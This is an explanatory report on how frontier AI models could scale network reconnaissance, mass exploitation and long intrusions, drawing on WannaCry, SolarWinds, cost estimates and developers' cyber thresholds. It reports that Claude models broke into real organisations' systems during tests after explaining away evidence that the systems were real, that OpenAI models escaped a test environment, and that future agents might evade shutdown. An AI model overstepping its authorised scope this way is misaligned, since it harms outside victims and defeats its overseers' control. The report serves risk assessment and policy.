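# AI-enabled network reconnaissance, mass exploitation and long-running intrusions as misuse risks of frontier models

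## What are network reconnaissance, mass exploitation and long-running intrusion?

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into computers, usually to steal data, spy, extort money or cause damage. The harm an intruder does depends largely on three abilities that determine which targets they find, how many they enter and how deep they get. The first, reconnaissance, is finding out which systems exist, what they run and where they may be weak. The second, mass exploitation, is using one or a few software flaws against many organisations in a short time. The third, long-running intrusion, is carrying out an attack inside a network over hours, days or longer, in many steps that depend on one another.

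Hackers could do all three long before AI, but frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now do much of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers the company caught using its Claude models. Its investigators note that criminals were already scanning the internet for unpatched machines and breaking into them before AI, and that AI has increased the scale and severity of these attacks.

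### The stages of an intrusion

Take an invented haulage firm, Harrow Freight, with 300 employees, one office network and a server through which its depots log in from outside.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance. A machine on the public internet responds when another machine contacts it, and the response often reveals what software it runs. The attacker learns from these responses, and from public material like job adverts, that Harrow has a remote-login server running software that is several months out of date. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, places reconnaissance before the attack. In practice, intruders do it again once they are inside, because most of a company's network is not visible from the public internet.

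The attacker next gains first access. Harrow's old software has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program or its set-up. The attacker takes control of one machine with an exploit, the code or action that takes advantage of the flaw. A deceptive email to a clerk might also have worked. The machine holds little of value, and Harrow's technician could update it at any moment, so the attacker needs a foothold, which is a hidden way back in. Footholds can outlast the original flaw. In the attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021, intruders left behind small programs that let them return even after the owners had installed the patch, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), an audit for the US Congress.

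The attacker uses the foothold to collect credentials, meaning passwords, keys and the digital tokens that prove a user's identity. With the technician's password, the attacker logs in to a second machine, finds more credentials and uses them to reach a third. Security specialists call this lateral movement. It is hard to spot because the attacker logs in just as the technician would. The attacker usually wants a domain administrator account, which controls most machines in a typical company network and, at Harrow, would give the attacker control of nearly the whole firm.

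The next step depends on the intruder's objective. A thief copies the customer contracts, an extortionist locks the dispatch system and demands money, and a spy may read the directors' email for a year without changing anything.

The same events can be divided into stages in other ways. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a seven-stage "Cyberattack Chain" from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious program), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (communicating with the machines now in the attacker's hands) and actions on objectives. They value such a scheme mainly because it helps defenders find the stages at which an attack is easiest to stop. Harrow, for example, could have updated its server, or noticed its technician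 logging in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar machine.

Each step depends on the one before it, so an intrusion gets harder as it gets longer. Suppose an intrusion takes twenty steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the whole intrusion has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of success. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, the chance of success rises to 99% for each step and about 82% for the whole intrusion. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a failed attempt can set off an alarm. But they show why success in a long intrusion depends so much on noticing mistakes and recovering from them.

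### Spread: WannaCry, 2017

The number of organisations an attacker can enter through one flaw depends a good deal on who knows about it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. An n-day has already been disclosed, usually with a patch that many users have not installed. A zero-day can become an n-day, as the Exchange flaws did. Attackers were using them as early as January 2021, Microsoft disclosed them in March, and by its count about 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk. Attackers can use either kind for mass exploitation, whether the software their targets share is an email server or, as in a 2026 campaign, the print-management program PaperCut.

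WannaCry exploited an n-day. It was both ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and a worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without human help. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). Although the NHS was not the specific target, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and infected another 603 NHS organisations, most of them family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

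The patch had been available for weeks before WannaCry struck, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent out critical alerts in March and April. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and most of the infected devices ran a version that Microsoft still supported. The attack spread widely, but NHS Digital believes that nobody stole patient data, and no NHS organisation is known to have paid the ransom.

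All the expert work came before that Friday. The US National Security Agency had known of the Windows flaw for several years and had developed the exploit, which then leaked. US prosecutors attribute the ransomware built around it to a North Korean state hacking team. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* (2018) named one programmer, and its *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks* added two more. No court has tested these allegations, and the number of people charged doesn't show how large the team was. Still, it is clear enough that skilled people found the flaw, wrote the exploit and built the worm, and that each additional victim then took the attackers almost no work.

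### Patience: SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

SolarWinds is a Texas company that makes Orion, a network monitoring product that many US government agencies used. Its chief executive said intruders were inside the company's own network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021) reports that, according to the heads of SolarWinds and the security company FireEye, the intruders put harmless code into Orion in October 2019 to see whether anybody would notice. Nobody noticed, and in February 2020 they added a real back door. From late March to early June, SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to customers in routine updates.

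The malicious file lay dormant for about two weeks, then collected information about the surrounding network and sent it to the attackers, who decided which victims were worth pursuing. SolarWinds estimated, according to GAO, that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the tainted update and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. The White House counted nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies as compromised.

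In *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*, written testimony to a Senate committee, Microsoft's president called the campaign "an identity attack" at its core (Smith, 2021). Once they had entered a chosen victim's network through the back door, the intruders looked for credentials that would let them read email and documents as the rightful owner would, and they hid their activity in legitimate network traffic. In some networks the back door stayed open for six to nine months. FireEye, one of the victims, uncovered the campaign in November 2020, about 22 months after the earliest known breach at SolarWinds.

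Smith told the senators that Microsoft had reviewed the engineering steps it had seen and estimated that such a patient operation took "at least a thousand very skilled, capable engineers". This is a guess based on the results, and Microsoft, which had itself been breached, had some reason to stress the intruders' skill. Smith also conceded that some of their methods were ordinary, such as trying common passwords, and that basic precautions would have limited what they got. The comparison with WannaCry would hold even if the true figure were well below a thousand. In the SolarWinds attack, the skilled work continued after entry, victim by victim, and the attackers followed up on well under 1% of the backdoors they had opened. GAO says they chose targets for their intelligence value. A shortage of skilled people may also have played a part, though nobody outside the Russian service knows.

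### Fixed automation and agents

Attackers automated parts of this work decades ago. A scanner sends the same requests to millions of internet addresses and records the replies, and a worm applies the same exploit to every machine it reaches. These programs are fast and need little labour, but they can only handle what their programmers foresaw. The WannaCry worm, for example, checked whether a particular web domain was active. When a security researcher activated that domain on the evening of 12 May 2017, copies of the worm everywhere stopped locking devices. A person running the attack by hand would have noticed the problem and worked around it, which the worm could not do.

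An agent is an AI model that uses software tools in a loop, acting, reading the result and acting again. Suppose one of Harrow's depots uses an unusual login system that returns an error message in Polish. A scanner finds no match in its list and moves on. An agent can read the message, infer which product produced it, look up that product's known flaws and change its plan, as a human intruder would. Anthropic reports that AI makes obscure set-ups understandable to attackers, and concludes that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from cases that the company itself describes as the most notable it found, not as typical. The mechanism is sound, though, because an agent can use an unexpected result that would stop a fixed program.

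A model alone only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic found that harnesses that are free to download now reproduce much of the set-up behind a suspected state-sponsored campaign that the company had described in a November 2025 report. In a set of test runs that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, Claude models also did roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without human intervention, alternating between reasoning and using tools.

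Researchers mainly use two kinds of test to measure how far an agent can get. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent must find a hidden piece of information, typically by solving one isolated security puzzle. A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks and defences. It can reproduce the whole network of a firm like Harrow, from the login server to the domain administrator's account. Capture-the-flag results give little evidence of whether a model can carry out the stages of an intrusion in sequence, so ranges matter for judging long intrusions and for deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards.

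When customers use a model through its developer's own service, the developer can monitor requests and close accounts. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it reported. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it.

### Misuse and unauthorised action by a model

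In misuse, a person directs the harm, as in the operations in Anthropic's threat report. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated attacks directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. A model can also break into a system when nobody wanted it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "malicious use", which requires an intention to cause harm, from "misalignment", an AI's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

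Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations without authorisation during security tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. A third broke into outside accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. OpenAI also disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

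Anthropic first attributed its incidents mainly to operational failure. By September, it instead judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise. The distinction between the two categories is therefore slightly unclear here, because people had instructed the models to attack something, though not these organisations.

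Misuse and unauthorised action still need different remedies. A developer counters misuse by trying to detect the person giving the orders and to make the model refuse them. It counters unauthorised action by isolating the test environment and training the model to check what it has permission to touch. The accidents are still evidence of the models' capacity for misuse, because breaking into a real company takes the same skill whether the model has misidentified its target or a criminal has chosen it. Anthropic had run the models without the cyber safeguards that come with its released products, as is standard in such tests, so the accidents show what the models can do without those restraints.

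## Why are these three abilities singled out as misuse risks?

An expert who breaks into company networks by hand has to study each one, so they can work on only a few at a time, and most organisations never get that much attention. If software can do the studying and much of the breaking in, the number of targets depends mainly on how much computing power the attacker can pay for. The attacker can then do far more harm by using existing techniques on more victims.

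### The arithmetic of scale

The argument fits into one line:

expected compromises = attackers × targets attempted per attacker × chance of success

AI could raise all three factors. A model that handles the difficult steps lets less skilled people attempt an attack, which increases the number of attackers. Reconnaissance and mass exploitation mainly increase the number of targets each attacker can try to compromise. Reconnaissance also improves the chance of success, because the attacker knows what the target is running. The ability to sustain a long intrusion improves the chance of success when the attacker's goal is to reach the customer database or the domain administrator's account, not just one machine.

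Suppose ten criminals break into company networks by hand, then switch to AI agents that are much less skilled than they are.

| | By hand | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 10 |
| Targets attempted per attacker per year | 20 | 5,000 |
| Chance of success | 30% | 1% |
| Expected compromises per year | 60 | 500 |
| Cost per attempt | $10,000 | $50 |
| Cost per compromise | about $33,000 | $5,000 |

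Even though the agents fail 99 times out of 100, the gang breaks into more than eight times as many companies with them as with people, for a total of $2.5 million instead of $2 million. The agents would break into fewer companies than the people only if their success rate fell below 0.12%.

The lower cost per attempt also makes more targets worth attacking. An attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success multiplied by the value of the loot exceeds the cost. Suppose the data of Harrow Freight, the invented haulage firm, is worth $20,000 to a thief. An attempt by hand has an expected return of $6,000 but costs $10,000, so the gang leaves Harrow alone. An agent's attempt has an expected return of only $200 but costs $50, so Harrow becomes worth attacking.

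Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls Harrow's old protection "attacker scarcity". Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gives the example of a software firm with 50 employees. Such a firm runs little risk of a targeted, expert intrusion, even if its defences are poor, because the few people who could carry one out have more valuable targets.

Failed attempts matter too, because defenders may have to investigate many of them. In the example, they rise from 140 to 49,500 a year. Irregular expects this increase to overwhelm security teams that rely on human analysts to sort alerts. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also see a near-term advantage for attackers and warn of autonomous attacks on a scale that human defenders can't handle.

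The formula makes the growth look smoother than it would be. The chance of success probably falls as the number of targets grows, because attackers run out of easy victims and defenders warn one another. The attempts also aren't independent. If the gang relies on one flaw, a single patch can ruin the campaign, but a flaw that nobody has noticed can let the gang into thousands of companies at once. An average of 500 compromises a year could therefore come from several years with few compromises and one year with thousands.

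Labour isn't the only limit on attackers, either. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a longer version of the formula that also multiplies by the damage from each successful attack. They applied it to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and compared a world without useful AI with one in which attackers had the best models of October 2025. Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of the change. Their reasons were that more attempts bring a greater risk of being caught and that attackers lack the infrastructure to make them.

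The low ranking of attempts challenges the argument from scale, but the evidence for it is weak. Most of the estimates came from a Claude model playing five invented experts. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attempts were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The low ranking may therefore come partly from the method. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative. In the same models, successful ransomware attacks rose much more against small firms than against large ones, roughly as one would expect if cheaper attempts make small firms worth attacking.

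### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues made the first full statement of the risk in 2025. They distinguish three kinds:

- Capability uplift means that AI improves people's skills, so more of them can launch sophisticated attacks.
- Throughput uplift means that attackers can work faster and on a larger scale.
- Autonomous systems bring new risks of their own, for example by doing reconnaissance or deceiving people without an operator.

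Rodriguez and colleagues' central claim is that cost has kept most attackers away from advanced operations, and that AI could remove this barrier by making the expensive stages cheap. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. They propose to track the change as economists track inflation, by choosing a "basket" of typical attacks and measuring how AI changes the cost of each stage.

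Researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, along with records of other incidents. They used this analysis to choose seven types of attack, including phishing, malicious software and zero-day attacks.

Rodriguez and colleagues then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts how many days a Google specialist of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat each stage of 13 major attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. They converted the days into costs at $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

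| Stage | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious program) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

SolarWinds is an outlier in the final stage, actions on objectives, where including it raises the average cost from $16,500 to $525,000. This fits a campaign in which the skilled work continued after entry. In most of the other attacks, the expensive work came before entry.

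These figures are rough. The experts all worked for one company, and only one expert made the initial estimate for six of the attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues also picked the attacks for their exceptional impact, so the breakdown of costs may be quite different for a typical criminal break-in.

Still, the shares help estimate how much partial automation could achieve. If AI did all the reconnaissance and weaponisation for free, the average attack would cost about 55% less, so the same budget would pay for a little over twice as many attacks. To run a hundred times as many attacks with the same staff, attackers would need software to do 99% of the work. Automating one or two stages makes attacks cheaper, but the stages that people still do by hand soon limit the number of attacks.

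Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), allowing it 30 actions per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It succeeded most often at staying hidden (40%) and writing malicious software (30%), and much less often at reconnaissance (11%) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). It made simple errors in its commands, fell back on generic strategies and sometimes kept trying small variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI at that time mainly gave attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough abilities.

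These model results are out of date. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts worked, so the score shows what a persistent attacker might get from the model, not how reliable it was. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 new challenges that each simulated a whole attack, but that result is also a year old now and is weak evidence about current models.

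The method has lasted better than the scores. In the same report, Google DeepMind still estimated the cost of each stage of major attacks and added an estimate of how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate.

In their conclusion, Rodriguez and colleagues name network reconnaissance, widespread exploitation of vulnerabilities and long-term attacks as misuses to assess and counteract. They make a good case for reconnaissance with their cost estimates, but their case for long intrusions depends heavily on SolarWinds. For mass exploitation they offer mostly reasoning, since a model's solve rate on single challenges doesn't measure how cheaply it could repeat a success against hundreds of organisations.

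### Single steps or the whole attack?

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do, so the choice of which abilities to measure affects which safeguards are applied.

Irregular argues that early frameworks had an "autonomy-first bias" because they mainly assessed whether a model could complete an entire attack without human help. If testers count only complete attacks, a model that manages nine stages out of ten scores zero, even though it could save an attacker most of the work. Gemini 3 Pro may be an example, since it completed none of the 13 full attacks but solved nearly all the hard challenges that tested single bottleneck tasks.

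Irregular gives the example of an expert-level challenge in which the model has to find and exploit a flaw in an unusual system for checking digital signatures. Irregular says that until recently, tasks like this separated the best models from human experts. A criminal group with no cryptographer can't carry out an attack that includes such a step, however much time it has. A model that does this one step makes the attack possible, even if people do everything else.

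This is also why the earlier calculation understates the effect of automating steps. It assumed that the attacker already had every skill the attack needed and only wanted to save time. When a step needs a rare specialist, automating it increases the number of attackers as well as the number of attempts each can make. The reasoning in Irregular's article is convincing, but the article doesn't measure how far costs have fallen, so the size of the effect is still unknown. Irregular also sells the kind of testing the article recommends.

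In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Ee, Rosen and colleagues focus mainly on more capable systems. These could plan and run a campaign against a well-defended network for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. At a minimum, such a system would match about ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million, roughly the level of a major ransomware gang. They concede that weaker systems can also change cybersecurity, but they set the bar this high because they think autonomy across the whole attack brings dangers that making individual steps cheaper doesn't.

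One of these dangers is misuse. A single operator could do work that now takes an organisation. They could also leave fewer traces, because people risk giving themselves away when they set up servers or reconnect lost machines. A mid-level criminal group might gain skills that only leading intelligence agencies have today.

The other dangers arise when the operator is no longer fully in control. A system that could obtain its own computing power and money, coordinate copies of itself, avoid shutdown and improve its methods might keep running after its operator could no longer stop it. Ee and colleagues consider this more speculative and unlikely with early systems. They also worry that an autonomous attack on a military network could accidentally reach systems connected to nuclear command and leave governments little time to work out what happened. They consider 2028 to 2030 a reasonable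 guess for when such autonomous systems will become feasible, based on an extrapolation of recent trends that they call naive.

Irregular would probably disagree most with Ee and colleagues about a model that makes every stage ten times cheaper but still needs a person to direct it. Irregular would already count this as the change defenders should prepare for, while Ee and colleagues would see a serious development that falls short of the systems they define. Irregular's view is more persuasive on misuse, because attackers can profit from such a model long before anyone builds a fully autonomous one. Autonomy still matters for scale, because the work left to people limits how many attacks the same staff can run.

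Testers therefore need to know both how much each stage costs with AI and how far a model gets without help. Both are hard to measure. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tracks autonomy by how long human experts would need for the tasks that models can complete. It calls this an inexact predictor, since models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. The tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite are also self-contained, so they have the same weakness as capture-the-flag challenges.

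### Hadn't attackers automated this already?

Attackers could target huge numbers of computers with scanners and worms like WannaCry long before AI could help them, so it is fair to ask what AI agents add.

These three abilities are singled out mainly because AI agents can adapt to each victim, which fixed programs can't do. Tailoring an attack this way has needed people, and the SolarWinds attackers followed up on fewer than 100 of as many as 18,000 customers. If agents had let them follow up on 5%, there would have been about 900 victims. The attackers might not have wanted that many, because each additional intrusion risked discovery. A criminal gang that cares less about secrecy would have little reason to limit itself.

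This answer holds only if models adapt, and the evidence on that changed quickly. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed to adapt and repeatedly tried approaches that had already failed. That July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach when something didn't work. Anthropic was assessing its own model, though it ran the tests with Pattern Labs.

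The objection holds for the simplest mass attacks. When thousands of machines share the same flaw and the attacker wants to do the same thing to each, a fixed program is faster and cheaper than an agent. AI can still help such an attacker find the flaw and write the exploit beforehand, or sort through the data the program collects. Attacker scarcity protected a company like Harrow from intruders who would spend days studying its particular network, though not from every attack, since ransomware gangs attacked small firms before they had AI. Cheap, adaptable agents could remove that protection.

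## At what point do developers and governments call the ability dangerous?

A developer whose model is good at hacking has to decide when to add safeguards, delay the release or stop training. Many companies write down in advance how they will decide. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. For cyber risk, most frameworks use capability thresholds, and their wording matters. If a company looks only for zero-days in well-defended software, a model that could break into 10,000 neglected firms like Harrow Freight might never cross its threshold.

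### From threat scenario to threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how a company can turn a general worry into something it can test. The company typically starts with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. It consults security experts and looks for precedents like the Morris worm of 1988 or NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017. It then writes a scenario that specifies who attacks, which flaws they use, what they do at each stage and how much damage they cause. Finally, it looks for the stages at which an attacker would need AI or gain a lot from it, much as Rodriguez and colleagues did with the 13 past attacks they studied, and uses those bottlenecks to decide what to test.

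OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes three dangerous scenarios. In the first, an attacker develops an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system, as WannaCry did. In the second, an attacker disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure. In the third, a major intrusion into the international financial system costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs to find flaws, write reliable exploits and keep an intrusion going.

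The frameworks deal with severe harm, which excludes most cybercrime. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a break-in costs a small firm $100,000, an attacker would have to hit two million such firms to do $200 billion of damage. OpenAI also requires the harm to be new, meaning attackers couldn't cause it on the same scale or at the same cost without frontier AI, so an old kind of attack can qualify if AI makes it much cheaper.

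Microsoft's framework, as the Forum quotes it, has four levels, from low to critical. At the low level, a model can gather public information about cyber threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. At the medium level, it helps an unskilled person with phishing or with identifying targets. At the high level, it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. At the critical level, it helps an unskilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Identifying targets, the part closest to reconnaissance, appears only at the medium level.

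Two thresholds recur in the frameworks of the Forum's members. One is a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that carries out a whole attack without human help. Irregular worries about models that help with a single difficult step, which doesn't clearly meet either threshold. The Forum also concedes that the frameworks contain little about highly skilled attackers such as state hacking teams, although these may be able to do the most harm.

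It also leaves open whether a company should add up the help its model gives to thousands of novices or count only help that lets a single attacker do enormous damage. This matters for mass exploitation because, under the second approach, many small gangs could together cause severe harm with a model that never crosses the threshold. Companies also haven't agreed on how much help is "significant" or what protection makes a target "hardened".

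### Four companies' thresholds

The table compares the cyber thresholds of four developers. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). The Frontier Model Forum recorded the wording for Anthropic and Meta in January 2026, and Anthropic has since revised its policy.

| Threshold | Scale | Autonomy | Hardened targets | Zero-days |
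|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up operations | Automates whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "Reasonably hardened" | Not named |
| OpenAI, Critical | "Many" critical systems | Works without human intervention, or from a high-level goal alone | Hardened | Working exploits of all severity levels |
| Google DeepMind, single level | Added harm "at severe scale" | Not named | Not named | Not named |
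| Anthropic, January 2026 | "Extensive" intrusions | Enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not named | New chains of zero-day exploits |
| Meta, January 2026 | A corporate-scale network, popular software, or fraud causing widespread damage | Automates a compromise from end to end, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | Protected according to best practice | Critical ones, exploited before defenders can patch them |

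None of the four companies names reconnaissance in its thresholds. OpenAI and Meta cover it indirectly, because a model can't automate a whole attack without it. But a model that only mapped thousands of networks for human intruders would not meet Meta's thresholds. It might reach OpenAI's High level, depending on whether OpenAI considered the mapping a bottleneck.

OpenAI's High level comes closest to naming mass exploitation, since it applies to models that remove the obstacles to attacking on a larger scale. Meta's threshold for zero-days in popular software partly covers it, because many organisations run the same programs. Anthropic's wording leaves it out, unless "extensive" intrusions means intrusions into many organisations. None of the four mentions n-days, although WannaCry spread by exploiting one.

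Developers pay more attention to long-running intrusion. OpenAI and Meta describe end-to-end attacks, and Anthropic mentions network intrusions that are hard to detect. OpenAI also studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It treats this as a research topic and has set no High or Critical level for it.

Google DeepMind doesn't name any of the three abilities. It asks only whether a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This wording is broad enough to include an attack on thousands of small firms through an n-day, but outsiders can't tell from it which test result would put a model over the threshold.

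When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its cyber level to get some warning before a model reaches it. Once a model reaches that level, the company must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must accept it before release. When judging the risk, Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. It recommends protecting the model against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It thinks stronger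 protection against state hackers would probably not justify the harm to innovation, partly because defenders can automate their work too.

These safeguards against misuse apply to release, not to further development or internal use. Google DeepMind covers risky internal use separately, in the part of its framework on misaligned models. OpenAI's Critical level covers both misuse and misalignment during development, which looks sensible after the test incidents of July 2026.

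Anthropic (2026) described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary when it announced version 3.0 in February. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), in effect since 8 July, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the fullest public example of a company applying its own cyber threshold. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had reached Critical. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

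Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI delayed this work both because of the threshold and in response to the July break-out, in which other OpenAI models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

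On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model alongside *Safety overview* (2026) two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and tests whether the model can turn it into a working exploit. Astra got a perfect score on all 41 flaws. OpenAI cautioned that the model's memory of old vulnerabilities may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

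OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far less output. It also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. But every task in both tests starts from a known flaw, so the tests mainly measure how well a model can exploit n-days.

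The expert-led tests are more directly relevant to the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. One target was a widely used, hardened browser. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and built an exploit that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours.

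The other target was the core of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. These times are elapsed hours, and Astra could use up to 64 helper agents at once, so the total working time across agents was probably much longer.

Irregular tested Astra separately, in cooperation with OpenAI, and reached a more restrained conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Astra found zero-days in targets including a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on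 a fully hardened target.

The two sets of results are compatible if OpenAI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened". In Irregular's browser test, for example, Astra exploited a browser with one of its main protections switched off, whereas OpenAI reports a success against the official release. But OpenAI's threshold also requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and a strict reader could say that one browser and one operating system fall short of that. OpenAI could reply that these are among the best-defended programs in common use, so a model that breaks them could probably break many others. The higher rating seems reasonable because, if it was wrong, it caused an unnecessary delay of some weeks, while a rating that was too low could have given criminals the ability without adequate safeguards.

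The rating is better evidence about some of the three abilities than others. A model can reach Critical either by finding and exploiting zero-days or by carrying out a new kind of attack from a high-level goal, and OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the zero-day condition. Finding zero-days in a common browser creates a serious danger of mass exploitation, but it doesn't show that a model can move through a company's network for weeks without being caught. The second condition comes closer to requiring that ability.

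### European and Californian law

Lawmakers have adopted much of this approach. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, among other laws.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names cyber offence as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. The definition covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, by making such attacks much easier to attempt or much more damaging. Its examples include automated discovery of vulnerabilities, the generation of exploits and the scaling of attacks, so mass exploitation clearly falls within the code. The definition doesn't require autonomy or mention reconnaissance.

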